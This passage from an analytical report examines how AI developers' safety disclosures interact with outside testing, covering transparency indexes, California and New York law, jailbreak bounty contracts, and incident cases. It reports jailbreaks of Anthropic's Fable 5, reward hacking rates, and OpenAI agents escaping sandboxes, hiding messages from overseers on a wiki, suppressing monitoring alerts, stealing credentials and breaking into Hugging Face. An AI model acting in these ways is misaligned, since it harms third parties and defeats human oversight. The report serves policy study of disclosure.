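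The answers about politics and looking bad describe ways that disclosure can hurt a developer. In Kartik and colleagues' model, separate outside evidence discourages disclosure when publishing hurts the developer more than hiding does. Bias is politically awkward to report and outsiders test it heavily, so if outside testing has reduced developers' disclosure on any of the seven topics, bias is the most likely one.

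### An index that fell from 58 to 41

The best-known measure of AI companies' openness gives each company one point, up to 100, for each specific fact it discloses, such as the computing power used in a model's final training run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The average was 37 in 2023. The 2025 edition still appeared to be the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it and warned readers that the criteria had changed.

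The warning is justified, because three things changed at once.

The average score in the index fell 17 points from 2024 to 2025, partly because the list of companies changed. Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 index were also in the 2024 one, and their average fell by five or six points, to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 21.

The questions also changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine stayed the same. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says the team made several indicators harder to satisfy. For example, a company used to get a point for describing almost any of its model's capabilities, but now has to list the ones it deliberately trained for.

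Finally, fewer companies took part. All 14 companies in the 2024 index wrote their own reports, but only seven did in 2025, and Wan and colleagues compiled the other six reports from public information. Those six companies scored about half as high on average as the seven that wrote their own, partly because a company can use its report to release facts that nobody could otherwise find. Mistral lost 37 points after it stopped filing a report and its flagship changed from an open model to a closed one. Without Mistral, the returning companies fell by only one or two points on average, although IBM gained 31 and Meta lost 29.

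So the headline number is poor evidence that developers in general are disclosing less. But some companies did stop disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Outsiders can't learn any of these facts by using the model, so crowding out is an unlikely explanation here too.

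Companies were more willing than before to explain why they withheld information. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, including that details of its training data could help people poison it and that details of computing power could help rivals and attackers reverse-engineer its models.

Of the 13 companies in the index, 12 published evaluations of their model's capabilities at release, but only four published evaluations of its risks. Five named the outside bodies they had contracted to evaluate risks, and three reported how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM published what outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help companies sell their models, while risk results may expose the companies to lawsuits.

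### When an outsider asks for specific facts

The index is a form of outside scrutiny, and it has led companies to disclose more. In the 2024 edition, companies each released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, after Wan and colleagues sent out draft scores, companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by nearly ten points. Some companies revealed for the first time how they protect their models from theft.

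This may be the most direct evidence that an outsider can increase disclosure by AI developers. The facts appeared in reports that companies wrote for the index, so it is hard to believe that they would all have come out anyway. However, the index publishes whether a company will reveal particular facts and doesn't test for flaws. This makes it closer to Ebert and Schneider's outsider, who reveals only that the company is holding something back.

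The effect also depends on whether companies cooperate. One that declined in 2025 said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, though the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

### Grades for safety reporting

The transparency index covers topics from water use to whistleblowing, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) focuses more narrowly on safety. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the evidence. Five of the companies also answered a survey.

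| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

The risk assessment grade covers a company's own tests and how far it opens its models to outside testing, independent review and bug bounties. The three companies with the best grades for risk assessment also had the three best grades for information sharing. Outside testing may encourage disclosure, but the pattern fits equally well if careful companies do more of both. The same experts gave both grades, so the grades may not be independent. The information-sharing grade also reflects a company's positions on regulation, not just how much it discloses.

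Someone could also read the grades the opposite way, as evidence that outside discovery replaces disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were the hardest for FAR.AI to break, share far more than xAI, whose model was the easiest. But heavy spending on safety could explain both why a model is hard to break and why its developer shares more.

A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release and what to do about it. Outsiders can criticise the plan, but only the company can commit to it. The Future of Life Institute told four of the nine companies to publish a full framework. The other five had published or updated more complete frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so regulation is more likely than outside testing to have prompted them.

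More complete frameworks didn't always contain stronger commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and some of these companies made pausing depend on what competitors did.

### Who can supply which facts

Taken together, the surveys give a rough map of coverage overlap:

| Kind of fact | Developers | Outsiders |
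|---|---|---|
| Bias, hate speech, performance in different languages | Can report; often brief or silent | Report often and in detail |
| How rival models compare under identical conditions | Can report, but have a stake in the result | Report for popular models |
| Energy needed to run a model | Can report; few do | Can measure it for open-weight models |
| Training data, computing power and cost | Can report; few do | Can estimate at best |
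| When a model would be too dangerous to release | Can report; some do, often vaguely | Can't supply |
| Pay and conditions of data workers | Rarely report | No evaluations in Reuel and colleagues' survey |
| Whether test questions were in the training data | None of the 13 companies in the transparency index reports this adequately | Can seldom check without the data |

Outsiders add most to what a developer says about itself in the second row. In late 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a tracker that compares models from many developers on 17 risks, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, which relays a TechCrunch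 article. If a developer published only its own rate, readers would have trouble judging it.

Outsiders cover popular models much better than obscure ones. Release documents for three models from the Chinese company iFLYTEK scored zero on all seven of Reuel and colleagues' topics, and the survey found only three outside evaluations of them. Outside work can't replace much developer disclosure for models like these because there is very little of either.

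The problem in the last row of the table also affects outsiders' work. If a public benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, the model may score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. An outsider who runs the benchmark gets the same inflated score as the developer, so the outsider's result adds less assurance than it seems to.

The overlap can vary, as evaluations of environmental cost show. None of the 184 outside evaluations of Anthropic's models concerned the environment, compared with five of the 11 for Ai2, a nonprofit that lets anyone download its models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and measure how much electricity it uses, although this doesn't reveal how much was used in training.

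Outsiders can study a model's training only if the developer discloses some information about it. Meta reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours of processing on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours if the chips ran at full power. It also reported emissions of 1,999 tonnes, or about 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for American electricity. Nobody outside Meta could have made this check if the company had not disclosed the processing time, so for facts like these, outsiders discover less when developers disclose less.

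## What laws, bounty contracts and reporting channels require

California, New York and the European Union now legally require developers to disclose some of what they used to disclose voluntarily. Outsiders face rules too, mostly in contracts that developers write, and these rules affect whether the flaws outsiders find become public.

### What developers must publish or report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the final text of a similar law, the RAISE Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

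| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the EU can now fine developers that break the AI Act |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The same | Summaries of the framework and of a report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce major risks |
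| What they send to officials | Summaries of risks from using models inside the company, usually every three months | The same | The full framework and model reports |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

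The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to state officials:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
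- a loss of control that kills or injures someone
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The list of incidents that developers must report doesn't include jailbreaks that nobody has used to do harm. If a researcher shows a developer a universal jailbreak for biological weapons that hasn't been used this way, the incident rules don't require the developer to tell anyone.

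Even when a developer must report an incident, the public learns little. California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials only have to review developers' reports.

Developers also choose the tests and the danger thresholds, and they can redact trade secrets and details that might endanger public safety or security. They must normally describe what kind of information they removed and why. This rule should encourage disclosure, as in Ebert and Schneider's model, because it reveals that the withheld information exists. But it applies only to the documents that the law requires, so a developer can still leave out an extra test that nobody knows about.

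Requiring developers to follow their own published plans partly prevents them from avoiding tests that might go badly. Once a large developer's plan promises a test, skipping it breaks the law, and readers know to expect a result. But the developer writes the plan and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The fines are small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company with the heaviest duties. In the earlier break-even example from Frenkel and colleagues' model, $1 million would offset crowding out only if the best and worst results differed in value by less than about $28 million. New York originally set its maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and then cut them by 90%. The EU's maximum is far higher, at $300 million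 for a company with $10 billion in sales.

A greater chance of getting caught may matter more to developers than the fines. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models and help officials review developers' frameworks. An Illinois law will add independent audits from 2027.

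New York's law also makes it riskier for developers to ignore outsiders. The 72-hour period starts once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't finished investigating, and an outsider's report could supply those facts.

### A complaint based on published documents

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

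OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work alone for long periods, and that it had found no such ability in its tests. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project argued that a less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

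Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the RAISE Act doesn't let private parties sue either. An outsider who catches a developer breaking its framework can therefore embarrass the developer, but needs officials to impose a fine. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project could make its case without testing the model, by comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety report OpenAI published alongside the model. Making published commitments binding gives outsiders an easy way to catch violations, which makes concealment riskier. It also makes detailed commitments riskier, since a company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston described SB 53's standard as very low because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

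### When a developer's own records count against it

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive and seeks changes to the company's business practices. Its two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not directly on SB 53.

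Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The suit cites a report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and an OpenAI research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI had also told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

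Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. His office says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. Orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost it far more. No court has ruled on the claims.

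This case doesn't show that candour is dangerous for developers, because the suit grew out of an attack on another company, which OpenAI probably couldn't have kept quiet for long. But the later reports did give the state more material, so lawyers at rival companies might still draw that conclusion.

Fear of lawsuits could also discourage developers from keeping records of flaws. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They argue that this gives developers an incentive not to acknowledge outsiders' reports. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

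Barton-Cooper had experienced this silence himself. In October 2025, he emailed xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. Fear of liability could explain the lack of a further reply, but so could a shortage of staff to handle reports.

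An outside report can make it riskier for a developer to conceal a flaw, even if nobody publishes the report, provided that the sender is free to produce it later. Ignoring the report may not be safer for the developer, since the sender still has a copy. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that calls its safeguards effective after receiving evidence of a working jailbreak will find it harder to use that excuse.

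### What bounty hunters agree to

Outsiders often break a developer's rules when they look for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that usage policies forbid attempts to get harmful answers, and that legal protection for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to the most dangerous weapons, but only to finders who have been accepted into a bounty programme and have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic gives participants free access to a model for testing, which makes it cheaper for them to search for jailbreaks.

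Participants in Anthropic's programme can say publicly that it exists and that they belong to it, but very little else. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic can publish whatever they submit, and it grades submissions itself using an internal rubric. OpenAI's agreement similarly restricts disclosure of all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

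These contracts make an outsider's discovery the developer's private information. Extending Frenkel and colleagues' uniform example shows how much this could matter. Suppose, as before, that the developer has a result half the time. When it has none, outsiders find one half the time, but they report it only if it is below 0.5, because bounties reward successful attacks.

| What outsiders do with the flaws they find | Developer's disclosure threshold | Audience's mean squared error |
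|---|---|---|
| There are no outsiders | 0.414 | 0.057 |
| Publish them | 0.449 | 0.051 |
| Report them only to the developer | 0.413 | 0.057 |

A confidential bounty leaves the public almost exactly as badly informed as if nobody had looked for flaws. The developer learns more, but most of what it learns is bad news that it prefers to hide. The public knows about the bounty and takes it into account, but this barely changes the developer's threshold for disclosure.

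The example leaves out repairs, which are the main purpose of a bounty and can make users much safer.

Secrecy requirements may also deter some of the people a bounty is meant to attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe online complaints about OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5, including one from a potential participant who thought the non-disclosure agreement was a lot to ask. They say many jailbreakers publish on X instead. The contracts then stop people who might have waited for a fix from publishing at all, but do not bind those who publish immediately.

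If a bounty participant finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, Anthropic's terms, read literally, stop them from warning the other developers without Anthropic's consent. It is also unclear whether participants can report it to the government. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from warning officials about catastrophic risks, but bounty participants aren't employees.

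### The case for confidentiality

Secrecy can protect the public, because a working universal jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers. A bounty's test questions also become less useful if everyone can prepare for them.

The details of a jailbreak may need to stay secret even after the developer has fixed the flaw, because the attack may still work when reworded or on a rival's model. This is seldom a reason to withhold the fact that a safeguard failed, how serious the failure was or how long the repair took. Those facts would be useful to customers and regulators but of little use to an attacker. A permanent ban on disclosing anything protects the developer's reputation as well as the public.

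Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it asks people to report them through its products. This is reasonable for flaws such as bias, which no single patch removes. A company that paid for every offensive answer could also get a flood of reports like the one that made curl close its bounty.

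The argument is weaker for universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gave no acknowledgement or way to follow up. Another was a legal form with a warning that a report might lead to no action. Neither let them explain how the jailbreak worked, which an engineer would need to know to fix it.

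Anthropic's practice suggests that permanent secrecy isn't always necessary. Its channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, opened after Fable 5 was suspended, doesn't pay researchers but lets them warn other developers and publish on a coordinated timetable.

### Safe harbours and shared reports

A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against researchers who test a system in good faith and follow certain rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called on AI developers to offer one, along with a standard format for flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to every affected company. Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the paper also urged governments buying AI to favour systems that outsiders have evaluated.

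In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised the state that whistleblower protections and safe harbours for outside evaluators could both increase transparency. California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections but no safe harbour. New York's law has no safe harbour either and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, also lacks whistleblower protections.

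The EU code goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give some independent evaluators access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find. The evaluators must follow rules on matters such as users' data and public safety. Developers can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, but they set the criteria for who gets access. It is unclear whether a bounty hunter would count as an independent evaluator. If one does, Anthropic's and OpenAI's confidentiality terms would be hard to reconcile with the code, which both companies have signed.

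Reporting a flaw also takes more effort than it should. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, including security channels at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore allow more openness about ordinary security flaws than about jailbreaks reported through their bounties. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

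FLARE-AI is a free tool meant to reduce this effort. The user first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. These answers determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are required. The tool then produces a machine-readable report, which the user can keep or send to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report centrally.

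Sending a report to several organisations makes concealment harder, because the developer can't assume that it is the only company that knows about the flaw, and others can show that somebody warned it. But FLARE-AI can't make the developer respond or free a user from a non-disclosure agreement. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions, but they haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

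People who receive flaw reports said it was critical to know whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, but only two of the 12 reporting systems included this question. The importance recipients placed on it suggests that the prospect of publication affects which AI flaws companies deal with first, as it does in other software.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade each jailbreak, warn affected developers and governments, and help the finder publish after developers have had a limited time to fix it. It would also publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and how long they took to fix. These figures would make it harder for a developer to hide a poor record, without revealing how to jailbreak the models. Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their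 grading rubrics and let researchers describe fixed jailbreaks in general terms.

### Evaluators that set their own deadlines

Outside evaluators can also decide in advance how they will publish. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy separates security vulnerabilities, such as universal jailbreaks, from behavioural flaws. Transluce generally reports security vulnerabilities to the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem and both sides agree to wait longer. It can still withhold dangerous details when it publishes.

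Transluce decides case by case whether to warn developers before publishing behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation and bad responses to users in a mental health crisis. This is partly because public knowledge of these flaws may help customers choose safer products without helping attackers. The distinction also makes sense for disclosure, because publishing a behavioural flaw without warning poses little risk to users and prevents the developer from publishing first to escape the penalty for silence in Frenkel and colleagues' model.

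Transluce may also give no warning to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Developers that want to hear about flaws in their models before the public does therefore have a reason to protect the people who look for them.

The policy exempts evaluations in which Transluce gets privileged access under a non-disclosure agreement. Some of the most important flaws can be found only with such access, so the developer may still control whether the public learns about them.

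## AI cases in which outsiders found or checked a flaw

Rules and contracts let AI developers decide much of what they say after an outsider finds a flaw, and several cases from 2025 and 2026 show what they chose to say. A case is useful evidence only if it is clear what the developer had already published, when it learned of the flaw, when outsiders published it, and what the developer published next. In the largest case, the order of events rules out one plausible explanation.

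### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards were the strongest the company had ever applied, and it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. Anthropic also warned at launch that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

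Three days later, the US government put both models under export controls. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained several software vulnerabilities and code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Amazon is an unusual outsider because it is a Glasswing partner and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

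Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Both accounts could be largely true if Anthropic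 declined to act because it thought the finding was trivial.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, users gained little safety in return for that inconvenience.

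Soon after the relaunch, Anthropic published a long list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow. They should block ransomware and, for now, professional penetration testing, but allow debugging and malware analysis. The classifiers often block a middle group of fairly low-risk tasks, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as a precaution. Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks and opened a channel for anyone to report them.

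This looks like crowding in, but the Amazon report probably wouldn't have had the same effect alone. Anthropic had lost its main new product for almost three weeks, a far larger penalty than any fine in SB 53. Much of what it published also helped its own case, since the list and the scale both support the view that the jailbreak was minor. Every disclosure model predicts that a developer under attack will publish favourable information. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether outside discovery makes developers publish results they would rather hide.

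### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The rating combines scores on four questions:

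- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The total sets a minimum rating, which Anthropic can raise, for example if no fix is likely soon. If the score on the first question is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a CJS-0.

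Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0, because every scanner can detect the vulnerability. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall without any repair, because rival models catch up. On Anthropic's account of its own tests, the Amazon finding would presumably rate at or near zero too. Anthropic helped decide how to rate such jailbreaks just after losing access to its market over one of them, though that doesn't make the scale wrong.

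On the fourth question, a technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a sensible measure of immediate danger, but if total scores are ever published, companies that persuade finders to stay quiet will appear to have less serious jailbreaks.

Some of the new openness was only towards officials. Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, notify it of significant jailbreaks, and send it misuse reports before publishing them. A regulator may act on that information, but customers choosing a model won't see it.

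### Why biology stayed closed

Participants in Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks still sign non-disclosure agreements, whereas anyone can use its cyber channel without signing one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to the strength of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The government had suspended a model over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic needed a credible process for such jailbreaks.

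The timing supports them, but there is another possible reason for the difference. Defenders can use a published software vulnerability to repair their systems, and Anthropic cites the security community's long experience that responsible publication helps defenders more than attackers. The public can't make an equivalent repair when somebody learns how to extract instructions for growing a pathogen. This is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, but not to hide that a safeguard failed, so outside pressure probably explains at least part of the difference.

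Anthropic has nevertheless disclosed a serious failure in its biological safeguards that outsiders would have struggled to find. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that the classifiers meant to stop help with biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the report and notes that most coverage led with something else. The disclosure is hard to explain if developers admit only what outsiders are about to expose. Anthropic may have made it because of a legal duty to publish risk assessments, or because it wanted the report to be believed.

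### What happened at Hugging Face

Before July 2026, OpenAI had published evidence that its models sometimes exceeded their instructions, including in the GPT-5.6 system card and in research on coding agents inside the company. It had treated this as a research question before its agents broke into another company.

In May, OpenAI was training new models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in many cases, away from one another. Agents found a way to leave notes for each other in an internal software store, which became a message board. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that some agents had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security staff who repaired the damage didn't know about the message board or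 understand what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed testing, and within days the agents had set up a new board.

The test behind the break-in required agents to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Most already had the answers they needed but kept going because they had read that the test would also check their method, although OpenAI's version didn't.

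Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI talk, reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

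Several related episodes came out later:

| Episode | What OpenAI knew | When outsiders published | When OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Connected it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July | 21 July, with a full report on 26 August |
| Thousands of posts on a German wiki, from 24 May | Leaders knew weeks before outsiders published, according to Reuters | 4 September | 5 September |
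| Probing of Hugging Face, 13 May | Knew by August that agents had stolen a user's credential | 16 September | The credential theft in August |
| Intrusion at RubyGems, a store of software packages | Nothing until outsiders found it, according to Reuters' sources | By mid-September | After outsiders did |
| Six cases of misbehaviour, the earliest in October 2025 | Knew from its own investigations | Not before OpenAI | 16 September |

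Only the wiki episode clearly shows a company hiding its failures. In the RubyGems episode, OpenAI seems not to have noticed the problem, so it had nothing to hide. That is a failure of monitoring, and no disclosure rule would have corrected it.

### How outsiders found the wiki

The wiki episode also shows that outsiders can sometimes discover what happens during a company's internal training. DSEwiki, a site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found roughly 17,000 posts by agents using more than 3,700 names, some of which referred to OpenAI. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents used the site to share answers and ways to escape their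 sandboxes.

The researchers didn't need access to the model or to OpenAI's records. When agents act on the open internet, they leave traces that anyone can read, so outsiders can find more of the flaws that developers can find. This could matter more than easier jailbreaks for some of the most worrying behaviour, which only developers used to be able to see. But it works only when agents act outside the company's systems and leave visible traces there.

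SiliconANGLE reports that the wiki was first visited from OpenAI's own network on 21 June, with browsing that resembled a person's, and that the agents stopped editing the next day. Outsiders published their findings 75 days after that visit. The visit alone doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders knew of the episode by then. Reuters reported that the leaders learned of it weeks before it became public and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

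OpenAI said that the posts weren't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described in its research. That is a real distinction, but a general warning about a type of behaviour gives poor notice to the people it affects. Readers of the GPT-5.6 system card would have known that the model sometimes overstepped, but not that thousands of posts had appeared on somebody else's website.

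### A dispute over what counts as disclosed

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that on 13 May OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send strangely formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way into the servers, but found no sign that the agents had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

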